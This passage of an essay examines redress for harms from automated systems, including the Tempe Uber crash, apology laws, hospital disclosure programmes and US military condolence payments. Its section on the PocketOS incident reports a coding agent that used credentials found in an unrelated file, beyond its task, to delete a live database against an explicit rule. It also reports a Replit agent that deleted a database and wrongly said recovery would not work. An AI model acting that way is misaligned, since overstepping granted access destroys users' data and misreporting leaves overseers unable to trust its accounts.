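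The individuals within a company still matter when the company is held responsible. Danaher points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people weren't satisfied with fines for banks and wanted individual bankers punished. A company's explanation also tends to pass through its lawyers, and the person who made a decision can usually say more about the reasons for it. The company should therefore explain the error and pay compensation, and it should name someone who knows the decision well to speak to the people harmed.

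This arrangement fails if there is no identifiable company. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that an AI agent may keep running after its owner dies, or that whoever controls it may hide behind anonymous shell companies. The person harmed may then have nobody to ask for an explanation, and could get money only from an insurer or a fund set up in advance.

### The moral crumple zone and the Tempe crash

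Responsibility can go wrong when nobody is blamed, when the wrong person is blamed, or when one person takes too much of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described such misplaced blame in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), drawing on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had limited control over it, and this protects the system and the company behind it.

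The best-known test of the idea on the roads is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car driven by the company's self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver, employed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but doesn't punish anyone, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving into the car's path. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. When the system recognised an emergency, with 1.2 seconds left, it held back from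 braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to stop the car reacting to false alarms. The emergency braking that Volvo had fitted was off whenever Uber's system was driving.

Vasquez had been looking down at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had inadequate procedures for assessing risk and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. It had cut the crew from two people to one, and managers rarely checked how the drivers behaved. The NTSB's other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of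 testing.

Uber reached a confidential settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging the company with a crime, but Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, after Uber had sold its self-driving business, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

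Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She had real control, so it was reasonable to blame her. Watching the road was her job, and doing it would probably have saved Herzberg's life. But she didn't write the software or decide that one person should monitor it alone for hours, a task people are known to do badly. Prosecutors charged the one person in the car and none of the people who made those decisions, which is roughly the pattern Elish predicted.

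The three burdens also fell on different parties at very different speeds. The family was paid in less than two weeks, more than five years before the criminal case ended, so they didn't have to wait for anyone to decide who was to blame. The fullest public account of why Herzberg died came after 20 months, from the NTSB rather than Uber. In the months after the crash, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation. This partly supports Danaher's prediction that people will direct unsatisfied anger at other targets, though the attackers may have had other grievances.

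Adding a human to approve each decision won't necessarily prevent this pattern. Sparrow noted in 2007 that fighter pilots might come to rely on a computer to tell them which aircraft were hostile, so a pilot could make the final decision to fire based on bad information they had no way to check. AI agents put users in a similar position when they request approval for hundreds of steps that nobody has time to read. A user who clicks "approve" on all of them may have been careless. But the company that designed the approval screen knew, or could easily have found out, that people would use it that way, and it should have to answer for that design too.

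## Apology: what it must contain and who can give it

An apology is the most familiar way to answer for a harm. Harmed people often distrust apologies because making one takes little effort, and lawyers often advise against apologizing because it can end up costing their clients money in court.

### The parts of an apology

The psychiatrist Aaron Lazare told The Forward that a successful apology needs acknowledgment, remorse, explanation and, if necessary, reparation. The philosopher Nick Smith asks for more in *I Was Wrong* (2008), where he describes a "categorical apology", the most robust and formal kind. In such an apology, among other things, the speaker is responsible for the wrong, names the principle they broke and speaks to the victim rather than to a third party. Smith's later book, *Justice Through Apologies*, reduces this to four duties: to give a detailed account of what happened,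 accept blame as appropriate, provide compensation and not repeat the wrong.

Between them, Lazare and Smith identify five parts of an apology: facts, fault, regret, repair and change. A welfare agency could cover all five in a short letter to the student with the false debt: "You never owed this money. We sent you a bill based on an average, without checking your payslips, and that was wrong. We regret the months of worry. We have refunded you and paid the interest on your loan. We no longer send any bill without checking payslips."

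Few official letters go that far. The statements below can all pass for an apology, but they tell the student very different things.

| Kind of statement | What the agency might write | What the student learns |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | "We are sorry you have had such a stressful time." | The agency knows they are upset |
| Explanation | "Our system spread your yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights." | Where the number came from |
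| Acceptance of fault | "We should have checked your payslips, and we didn't." | The mistake was the agency's, not theirs |
| Admission of liability | "We accept that the law obliges us to compensate you." | They have a legal claim |

Military condolences for civilian deaths often offer only sympathy. An explanation can also serve as an excuse. For example, "our system spread your income" doesn't mention the people who chose that method.

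An agency can make one of the last two statements without the other, since it can admit that it behaved badly even when no law entitles the victim to money.

One of Smith's tests for an apology fits machine errors poorly. In *Just Apologies*, Smith (2013) asks whether the offender refrains from calling the offence an accident or denying an intention to harm. That test works well for a violent husband, but nobody at Cruise intended to drag a woman along a street, and the company would be lying if it claimed otherwise. It can still take the blame for the choices that led to the accident.

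Smith also warns that a group's apology can hide the individuals who were to blame. A review of Lazare's book *On Apology* gives the insincere example of a spokesperson reading a letter full of excuses to a news conference. It is better for someone who took part in the decision to deliver the apology, as can happen in restorative meetings like those for British sub-postmasters.

### Why lawyers advise silence

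An apology that admits fault can become the other side's best evidence in a lawsuit. Smith reports that some insurers void a doctor's malpractice policy if the doctor tells an injured patient too much. The American Medical Association once warned doctors that "anything you say can and will be held against you". Company directors also worry that an admission would breach their duties to the company.

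These fears have some basis. *When An Apology Implicates A Doctor* describes a Malaysian case in which a doctor accidentally perforated a patient's uterus, which led to a hysterectomy. The doctor told her what had happened and apologised, and the apology became central to the court's finding of negligence.

Fear of lawsuits is one reason doctors tell patients less about errors than they think they should. *The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice* (2021) cites a survey of 338 American physicians in which 95% felt obliged to tell patients about harmful errors. Only 41% said they had ever disclosed a minor error, and only 5% a major one. Some of the others may never have made such an error, so these figures don't measure concealment directly.

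American states have responded with apology laws, which stop a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice case. Massachusetts passed the first in 1986, and by October 2020, 39 states and the District of Columbia had one. They come in two types:

- **Partial laws** protect sympathy only. North Dakota's covers statements of "apology, sympathy, commiseration, condolence, compassion, or benevolence".
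- **Full laws** also protect admissions. Arizona's list includes "responsibility" and "liability".

Suppose a surgeon says, "I'm so sorry you're in pain. I cut the wrong vessel." Under a partial apology law, the patient's lawyer can quote only the second sentence in court. Most states have partial laws. JD Supra's *Doctors, Don't Expect a Partial 'Sorry' to Reduce Liability* counted only five with full ones.

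The line between the two types isn't always clear. In *Stewart v. Vivian*, a man sued a psychiatrist after his wife died by suicide in hospital. He alleged that the psychiatrist had told him that his wife had said she wanted to kill herself. Ohio's law had previously been classed as partial, but the appeal court held that the word "apology" in the law also covers disclosing an error.

In England, the duty of candour requires only an "expression of sorrow or regret", which *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* calls at best a partial apology. Under health service policy, saying sorry is also not an admission of liability, according to *How does law and policy support providers of NHS healthcare in England*. This makes it safer for a doctor to apologise, but a patient can't infer much from the apology.

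If lawmakers extended full protection to apologies for automated system errors, companies could admit fault more freely, but victims could not use those admissions in court. The company usually holds the logs, so its admission may be the only proof a harmed person has. A fairer rule would protect the apology but require the company to give the victim its records of the error.

### The evidence from hospitals

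The best-known test of admitting errors took place at the University of Michigan Health System. Before 2001 the hospital usually passed a claim to a defence lawyer, but from July 2001 it investigated first. If it found a medical error, it admitted fault and offered compensation. If it found none, it explained why and defended itself.

Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*, examined 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007.

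| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

Most of the fall in claims was a fall in lawsuits, and the change in other claims was too small to rule out chance. The count included claims that began because the hospital disclosed an error, so if candour had led to many new claims, they should have appeared in it.

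The study had no control group, though, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. The hospital had also tied its investigations to quality improvement, so it may have harmed fewer patients. The study also cannot separate the effect of an apology from the effect of the money offered with it.

Kachalia and colleagues measured the programme's effects on the hospital, not on patients. The share of closed claims that ended in payment fell from about 50% to 43%, and total compensation fell by 59% relative to the hospital's revenue. That could mean there were fewer injuries and fewer weak claims, or it could mean that injured people settled for less. The study doesn't show which, though the difference matters for judging redress.

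A later study, published in *Health Affairs* in 2018 and also led by Kachalia, compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted such programmes with similar ones that hadn't. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, other outcomes didn't clearly change, and no hospital did worse. The result is weaker than Michigan's, but the comparison makes it more trustworthy. It suggests that hospitals can admit errors without paying heavily for it, though they shouldn't count on large savings.

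Apology laws have a worse record. In the *Stanford Law Review*, McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) studied eight years of a national insurer's records on 90% of the country's physicians in one unnamed specialty. For physicians who regularly performed surgery, the laws made no substantial difference to the chance of a claim or to the average payment. For the others, average payments rose in states with apology laws, and claims were 46% more likely to become lawsuits (Advisory Board, 2019).

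The economists Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu had found the opposite, with average payments about 13% lower under apology laws. Their data covered all specialties but included only claims that ended in a payment by or for an individual practitioner, so it left out claims that patients dropped or lost. McMichael and his co-authors had data on those claims, but only in one specialty and only under partial laws. Neither study is conclusive, although the newer one gives a fuller picture of who gets sued.

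### Why the programmes did better than the laws

The Michigan programme gave patients an investigation, an explanation and, where the hospital was at fault, an admission and an offer of money. An apology law can help patients only indirectly. It prevents some statements, usually only expressions of sympathy, from being used as evidence in court, which is meant to encourage doctors to talk more.

A bare expression of sympathy can alert a patient to an error without explaining it. Someone who falls ill after an operation already suspects the operation, but a patient who falls ill after ten years with the same family doctor may suspect nothing until the doctor says, "I'm so sorry this happened." The patient then has a reason to ask what went wrong, and a lawsuit may be the only way to find out. This would explain why apology laws hurt physicians who don't operate but made little difference to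 surgeons. *The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice* adds that partial apologies do less than full ones to reduce anger, and can be worse than none.

Michigan also had unusual advantages. It employed its doctors, owned its insurer and generally settled in its own name, so a doctor who admitted an error rarely ended up in the national database of malpractice payments. A company that builds and runs its own driverless cars could copy this fairly closely. The hospital with the faulty sepsis scores could not, because it would need two software suppliers to open their records and help pay the compensation.

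The financial argument for apologising probably carries over least well from hospitals. Patients know who treated them, and some would sue even if the hospital said nothing, so candour can prevent lawsuits. But telling people about a software error they would never have noticed creates new claims, so a company that copied Michigan should expect to pay more, at least at first. Its reason for apologising would be that it owes people an apology.

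When hundreds of thousands of false debts share a cause, the agency needs to investigate that cause only once. It can then send everyone the same account of the facts and work out separately what each person lost. Investigating each case individually, as Michigan's staff did with injuries, would be unworkable at that scale.

### The PocketOS confession

AI agents can now write fluent admissions of fault. One did so in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small American company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms.

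*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Crane, describes how Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details didn't match. It searched for other credentials and found a key in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database along with the backups that PocketOS could see.

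When Crane asked why, the agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." It said it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, hadn't checked, and had broken an explicit rule against destructive commands.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane had a three-month-old backup and spent the weekend rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway then found it could recover the data from separate disaster backups, and did so within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

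In *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, Farrant called the agent's message an apology. The message explains what happened and admits fault well, better than many companies do. But the text that Crane published doesn't express regret, offer repair or mention the rental firms, and the agent addressed it to Crane, who had asked for an explanation.

Railway recovered the database and changed its system so that deletions through this route can be reversed for 48 hours. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab said that its process for creating keys hadn't made the safer choice obvious. That comes close to accepting fault, but the post contains no apology. According to PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, Crane told a critic, "We owned our mistake", referring to keeping such a powerful key on a company computer. He still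 put most of the blame on his suppliers.

### Whether a machine can apologise

The argument that the agent's message couldn't be the apology that the rental firms were owed has two premises:

1. An apology can serve as redress only if the harmed person can hold the speaker to it, and the speaker can make repair and commit to change.
2. The agent met none of these conditions.
3. So its message couldn't serve as redress, however well it was worded.

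The first premise looks too strong as a definition of apology. A dying driver can sincerely apologise to a cyclist's family without having any money or living long enough to drive more carefully. Smith treats his list as a benchmark rather than a set of necessary conditions. The premise is more plausible as a claim about redress, because the family would still need someone else to pay for the funeral. It also matters that the driver gives up something by apologising, such as a chance to deny what happened, whereas the agent gave up nothing by confessing.

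Repair is the weakest of the second premise's three parts because it depends on what the agent has permission to do. The agent at PocketOS couldn't recover the database, but an agent with an undo function could put a stranger back on a waiting list in a second.

Commitment is harder because an agent doesn't necessarily carry anything over between sessions, so a promise made in one may have no effect in the next. Its developer can retrain it or give it a memory, but then the developer is the one keeping the promise. The confession gives another reason for doubt, since the agent had already broken a written rule against destructive commands, and a promise not to do so again would be the same kind of written statement. Railway's 48-hour delay is a better guarantee because it works regardless of what the agent writes.

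Holding the agent to its words is the hardest condition to meet. A rental firm can sue PocketOS or cancel its subscription, but it has no comparable recourse against the agent, which has no money or business to lose.

*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) goes further, on different grounds. It argues that chatbots can't apologise because they have no beliefs or intentions and aren't moral agents. In one of its examples, a user opened a conversation by telling Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot said it was "really sorry" and wanted to help make things right, before it had any way of knowing whether the mistake had happened.

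The example is damaging, because an apology that anyone can get by complaining carries almost no information. The claim about beliefs is more disputed, and Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers think language models have something like beliefs. The argument from accountability doesn't depend on whether they do, because even a machine that felt real remorse couldn't pay for a lost weekend's business.

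### The case for machine apologies

The best defence of machine apologies is that they can be useful without being sincere. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), in *AI Apology*, reviewed the research and identified three things an apology can do: comfort the recipient, reaffirm shared standards and pass on information. A user might learn from a machine's apology what went wrong, what the system can't do and how far to trust it next time.

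Early studies that Harland and colleagues cite found that apologies could repair trust in a robot. In one of them, though, people liked the robot again but did not think it quite as intelligent as before. Earlier work cited in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, found that users retain more trust in a machine that accepts responsibility, for example by naming the module that failed, than in one that shifts the blame. In a 2010 experiment that Magnus and colleagues describe, people who saw their dealings with a service robot as a social relationship responded especially well to an apology, while those with a more practical attitude responded better to compensation.

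These findings mostly concern whether users like a product, trust it or would use it again. A driver's family or a stranger at a gym never chose the product and may not care whether they trust it. For users, regained trust is good only if the system deserves it. Harland and colleagues warn that too much trust puts people at risk, and a warm apology from an agent that hasn't been repaired could lead people to trust it too much.

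The case for having the agent provide information is much stronger. Well before any company published an explanation, the agent told Crane which rule it had broken and what it had failed to check. Such accounts still need checking against the logs. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a user's database and said that restoring it wouldn't work. The user recovered the data, but someone who believed the agent might have given up.

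Magnus and colleagues accept that apologies from better systems could be informative if those systems expressed more remorse for graver errors and refused to apologise when nothing went wrong. A plain incident notice seems safer because readers don't have to guess how much a machine's remorse means. The stranger at the gym could receive one within seconds: "Software acting for another member removed you from the waiting list by mistake. Contact the gym manager to get your place back." The manager can then check the facts, restore the place and apologise.

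## Payment without admission of fault: military condolence payments

An organisation can pay someone it has harmed without accepting that the law requires it to. Lawyers call this an ex gratia payment. A condolence payment is an ex gratia payment that a military makes for a death or injury. Armed forces have made these payments for decades, and the American record shows what people receive when the organisation that harmed them can choose whether to pay.

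Few of the cases below were caused by machine error alone. They are relevant because militaries increasingly use software to help choose targets, and the same payment rules apply whether a person or a program picked the wrong building.

### Three routes to payment

A civilian abroad whom the US military has harmed could in principle get money in three ways.

| Route | When it applies | Who decides | What the payment implies |
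|---|---|---|---|
| Reparation | A state has broken international law, for example by deliberately attacking civilians | Usually governments, by negotiation or in an international court | The state had a legal duty to repair the harm |
| Foreign Claims Act | US forces cause damage, injury or death outside combat | A military claims commission | The claim had merit, and the money settles it in full |
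| Ex gratia payment | US forces or their partners cause damage, injury or death by using force | A commander | Nothing in law |

Reparation is the rarest form of redress. It depends on a wrongful act, and many attacks that kill civilians are lawful. The law of war lets commanders attack a military target even if they expect some civilian deaths, as long as those deaths wouldn't be excessive compared with the military gain. The Department of Defense's *Interim Regulations for Condolence or Sympathy Payments to Friendly Civilians*, issued in June 2020, state that neither US law nor the law of war generally requires the United States to pay for harm from lawful combat. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) points out that militaries rarely admit to unlawful attacks. Reparation has historically come after a war ends, if at all.

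The Foreign Claims Act of 1942 covers more ordinary harm, such as an army lorry hitting a parked car. Under the U.S. Code, people have two years to file a claim. A commission can pay up to $100,000, and the Treasury can pay any justified amount above that. The Act excludes harm from combat, except harm caused by aircraft that malfunction on the way to or from a combat mission.

This boundary has odd results for software errors. If a drone's navigation software fails on the way home from a mission and the drone crashes into a house, the family can file a claim. If the drone's recognition software mistakes the same house for an arms depot and the drone fires at it, the family has no claim because the damage came from combat, even though the loss is the same and the software was just as faulty. The 2020 rules also forbid commanders to make up the difference with a condolence payment for the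 value of the house.

### How the American system grew

US forces first made condolence payments where local people expected them. In Japan, Korea, Thailand and Micronesia, custom calls for a payment of sympathy to a victim or the victim's family, according to an army regulation published by FindLaw. The military calls these payments solatia.

According to Hunke, writing for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a campaign group, units began paying solatia from their operating budgets in Iraq in 2003 and in Afghanistan in 2005. Commanders in both countries could also draw on the Commanders' Emergency Response Program, a fund for urgent relief and rebuilding that soon covered deaths and injuries too. The two kinds of payment differed mainly in which budget they came from. Congress later extended the fund to Syria, Somalia, Libya and Yemen, and from 2014 its yearly spending laws added an overlapping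 power to pay. Under conditions preserved in the U.S. Code, the local commander had to judge the recipient friendly to the United States, the Foreign Claims Act must not cover the loss, and the enemy must not have caused it.

In December 2019 Congress replaced most of this with a single worldwide authority, section 1213. It allowed up to $3 million a year, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *US National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020* (2023). It also explicitly covered harm by coalitions and partner forces for the first time, and required the Pentagon to tell Congress every quarter what it had paid or why it had paid nothing, as Just Security's *Congress Expands Oversight of U.S. Payments for Civilian Deaths* explained.

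The 2020 rules, which implement section 1213, describe the payments as "nominal" and intended mainly to win and keep the support of local people where US forces operate. A commander with authority to pay can approve up to $5,000 for each civilian who is killed or injured or who loses property. More senior commanders can approve up to $15,000, and anything larger needs approval from the head of the regional command or that person's delegate. The offer should normally come within 90 days.

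These rules were meant to be temporary, with a replacement due by February 2022. Deadly mistakes in Syria and Afghanistan led the Department of Defense to adopt an action plan on civilian harm in August 2022, and then a formal instruction, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023).

Under the instruction, responses to harm aim to acknowledge the harm and the US role in it, express condolences, and help address the harm. Commanders' options include written or spoken acknowledgment, condolence payments, medical care, repairs, clearing unexploded weapons, and memorials. The instruction also tells commands to ask whether it is "more likely than not" that an operation harmed civilians. This test seems easier to meet than the one US forces used in Afghanistan in 2019. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Has a New Process for Paying for Civilian Deaths*, they accepted a claim only if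 their own intelligence could verify it.

Thompson and colleagues see the instruction as a significant shift away from paying only "friendly" civilians for strategic reasons. They are right about acknowledgment, but less so about money, because the instruction requires condolence payments to follow the regulations under section 1213. Those regulations still date from 2020, so the friendliness test still applies. The instruction also gives harmed people no right they could enforce in court.

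### From a report to a payment

A man in Yemen whose sister died in an air strike would have to get through six stages to receive a condolence payment.

1. He reports the death through an online form, a charity or a journalist. Staff need the date, time and exact place, and some reason to think that US forces were involved. Many people can't supply this, or don't know whose aircraft it was.
2. Staff look for a US operation that matches. If they can't find one, they can recommend going no further.
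3. A team that had no part in the strike assesses the evidence. The claim fails if the team thinks it more likely that the strike harmed no civilians, or that the sister had joined in the fighting and so lost her protection as a civilian.
4. A commander decides whether and how to respond. The commander may choose an acknowledgment without money, or nothing.
5. If the commander favours a payment, a legal adviser checks it, and the commander makes a good-faith effort to establish that the brother is "friendly to the United States". The rules forbid payment if the population of his area "as a whole" is at war with the United States, or if there is an undue risk that militants would seize the money.
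6. Somebody has to reach him safely with the offer, and he may turn it down.

The military first assesses what happened. The commander then decides whether to offer a payment, based largely on whether it would be useful. The brother can therefore establish every fact about his sister's death and still receive nothing.

A claimant can't appeal, but can send new information, which sometimes changes the military's finding years later. The Department of War's (also the Department of Defense's) *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which covers 2025, describes an April 2018 strike near El Burr in Somalia. The military had already admitted killing a woman and a child there. Civil society groups sent in more information, staff reviewed the footage again with new methods, and in 2025 the military accepted that it had also killed a teenage boy.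 The entry doesn't mention any payment.

### What the United States has paid

The Pentagon's first report on condolence payments, for 2019, lists 611, and writers have drawn different totals from it. Defense One's *Why Isn’t the US Compensating Families Torn Apart By Its Air Strikes?* (2020) breaks the figure down.

| Kind of payment in 2019 | Number |
|---|---|
| "Hero payments", for Afghans killed or injured while helping US forces | Just over 200 |
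| Property damage | 336 |
| Death or injury caused by US forces | 71 |

InterAction's *Making Amends for Civilian Harm* excludes hero payments and counts 407 of the 611 payments. Only 71 were condolence payments in the sense used here. The military made 65 of these in Afghanistan and six in Iraq, and they ranged from $169 to $35,000. Defense One puts the total for all 611 payments at $1,644,116, and Hunke at $1.54 million, so the average was under $2,700 by either figure.

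For 2019, the US military acknowledged killing 132 civilians and injuring about 91. If each of the 65 payments in Afghanistan covered one person, the military paid for about 29% of the victims it recognised. The UN mission attributed 559 deaths and 227 injuries to international forces, mostly American, which would lower the share to about 8%. Both percentages could be too low because one payment may have covered several people. A Pentagon spokesperson told The Intercept that US forces in Afghanistan offered condolence payments "at a relatively high rate", which was true compared with elsewhere. In Syria, the military made no payments for the 21 civilian deaths it acknowledged that year.

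After 2019 the payments almost stopped. The Pentagon made none in 2020 and one in 2021, the year US troops left Afghanistan.

The Department of War's report on 2025, a much deadlier year, found that three air strikes in Yemen during a campaign against the Houthi movement had more likely than not harmed civilians.

| Strike | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Sanaa, 6 April | 5 | 25 |
| Ras Isa port, 17 April | 80 | 171 |
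| Near Saada, 28 April | 68 | 47 |
| Total | 153 | 243 |

(The report's text swaps the two Saada figures; only the version in its table fits the totals.) Staff judged the reliable information on each strike to be "significant", although they had interviewed no witnesses and visited none of the sites. In all three cases the military decided that an ex gratia payment was not appropriate, and the report gives no reason. In February 2026 the military was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen.

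The 2020 rules suggest possible reasons. US officers could hardly meet families in Houthi territory, and the Houthis might have taken the money. These are reasonable objections to handing out cash in Saada, but they don't rule out a letter or a promise to pay when it becomes safe. The report counts as acknowledgment, because the department states in it that its operations killed these people. But the department wrote it for committees of Congress, and it doesn't name any of the dead or mention that the strike near Saada hit a detention centre for migrants.

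### The retreat from the 2022 plan

By 2025 the Pentagon was dismantling much of the system meant to produce better responses. The 2022 action plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, all due by the end of September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had not fully achieved any of the objectives.

The civilian-harm programme had made progress before the reversal. In February 2025 the inspector general rated seven of its 11 objectives as mostly complete and four as partially complete, although the same report's appendix lists six and five. Senior officials proposed scrapping or shrinking the programme that month, and by July the inspector general considered all 11 objectives at risk. No decision had been announced by April 2026, but many parts of the military had acted as if one had. The steering committee stopped meeting, and the army stopped paying for a database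 of civilian harm. One command said it had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025.

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains and advises commands, had about 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of September. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) calls this a cut of about two thirds, but a fall from 40 to nine is about 78%. Thompson and colleagues apply the same numbers to the Pentagon's whole civilian-harm programme, although the numbers cover only this centre. Other commands also cut staff, though some kept a portion of theirs.

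The 2023 instruction remains in force, and federal law requires the Pentagon to have such a policy. The inspector general warned that the department may no longer be able to comply with it, and asked for a plan. The Under Secretary for policy saw no need for one, saying that the department already complied and that its policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. A review is due by the end of 2026. The unfinished work includes an update of the 2020 payment rules, which is now more than four years late.

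### Iran Air 655

The best-known payment for a military error involving an automated system is much larger than any of these. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board, including 66 children. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that could track and engage more than 200 aircraft and missiles at once and run fully automatically.

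The captain, not Aegis, decided to fire. The navy's investigation found that the system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack. Thompson and colleagues attribute the disaster to human errors combined with misidentification by the system. It is a borderline case of autonomous system error because the crew had wrongly labelled the aircraft a fighter, and nobody properly checked that label against the system's other data.

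Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, nearly eight years after the shooting, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting liability. That came to $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. Even the lower amount is more than four times the largest condolence payment of 2019.

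In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the United States blamed on out-of-date maps. It again paid without admitting legal fault, giving $4.5 million for the three people killed and those injured. The lack of an admission therefore can't explain why condolence payments in Afghanistan were so small. A more likely explanation is that the victims in 1988 and 1999 had governments that could sue or make trouble, while an Afghan farmer dealt alone with a local commander.

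### The promise after the Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, as the last American troops were leaving Afghanistan, a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. Analysts had followed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, for hours and mistaken him for an Islamic State bomber. People watching video made this error, so the strike is an example of remote warfare rather than of software choosing a target.

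The military first defended the strike, but after journalists investigated, it admitted that the strike had killed only civilians. In October the Pentagon promised the survivors condolence payments of an unspecified amount and help moving to the United States.

This should have been an easy case for payment, because the Pentagon had accepted that the dead were civilians and said publicly that it would pay. Under the 90-day norm in its own rules, the offer would have come in November 2021. But the whole US military made only one condolence payment that year, so the relatives can't each have received one by then. There is no clear public record that the money reached them later.

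A public promise partly protects the people it names, because journalists can ask about it. It would have protected them better if it had specified an amount, a date and an official who had to report on delivery.

### Minab and the limits of "system error"

In February 2026, at the start of a war with Iran, American strikes on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, including 120 children, according to Thompson and colleagues. The US military was using AI on a large scale to help select targets, and many people suspected that AI had picked the school. Press reports have since traced the strikes to outdated data about the site and an overlooked note.

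Those reports don't establish whether Minab was an autonomous system error. It was one, like Robodebt's averages, if software turned an old database entry into a target and officers approved it without a proper check. If a planner instead took the school's location from an old file, it was a human mistake like the one in Belgrade, of a kind that long predates AI. Either way, somebody failed to keep the data current, and faster targeting makes old data more dangerous because people have less time to question each entry.

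CNN's sources said that a shortage of staff on civilian-harm teams was likely a factor. In the year it lost most of its staff, the Civilian Protection Center had been building a map of the civilian environment for the Maven Smart System, the military's AI software for planning and targeting. It had also tested an AI assistant that, in an exercise, cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97%. Nobody outside the military can say whether either tool would have flagged the school.

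By August 2026, more than five months after the strike, the Pentagon hadn't published its investigation or said whether it would acknowledge or pay for the deaths. More than two dozen senators had asked for the findings, and Congress had proposed limiting the defence secretary's travel budget until it got answers.

The rule against paying residents of an area whose population "as a whole" is at war with the United States could also exclude every family in Minab. Defense One criticised this rule in 2020 for treating an entire population as an enemy. The legal route that led to payment for Iran Air 655 looks closed too. Iran based that case on aviation treaties, which don't protect schools, and on a 1955 US-Iran friendship treaty, which the United States ended in 2019. The two governments could still negotiate a payment, but the families cannot force them to.

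### Dutch and British practice

The Netherlands has slowly moved in the opposite direction. In June 2015 a Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside blew up, destroying much of the surrounding district and killing at least 70 civilians. The Dutch public learned of its country's role only in 2019, from journalists. The government then put more than €4 million into rebuilding and other projects for the community, but it refused to pay individuals, and some survivors sued.

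A payment to a community can restore electricity or reopen shops, and nobody has to work out who lost what in a ruined district. But a widow may get no more from it than a neighbour who lost nothing. Community projects also look much like ordinary aid, so people may not recognise them as redress unless the government clearly explains why it is paying.

The Dutch handled a later case differently. In 2026 the defence ministry disclosed that it had conducted an internal investigation into a Dutch strike on a university building in Mosul ten years earlier, and had then offered the victims a formal apology and financial compensation. Thompson and colleagues also describe wider reforms, including a way for people to report harm and the regular publication of assessments. These grew partly out of talks the ministry has held with academics and civil society groups since 2021. Ten years is far too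 long to wait, but an investigation, an apology and an offer of compensation together come much closer to full redress than a payment alone.

Britain has paid more often. It awarded £32 million across more than 6,600 cases of civilian harm in Iraq and Afghanistan, an average of less than £5,000. The average probably covers very different harms, so it is a poor guide to what a bereaved family received. The number of cases does show that a military can process thousands of payments. Nevertheless, a review for the British defence ministry, summarised in April 2026, suggested investing more in investigating and responding to harm, and recommended updating the old arrangements for making amends.

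### Are condolence payments worth having?

Their main advantage is speed. A family that has lost its earner needs money for a funeral and for food long before a court could rule, and 90 days is a much better target than the eight years the Iran Air families waited. The payments are also well suited to machine errors that fall into the responsibility gap, because nobody has to prove that the attack was illegal or careless. According to Hunke, a payment doesn't prevent a later investigation into whether the attack broke the law.

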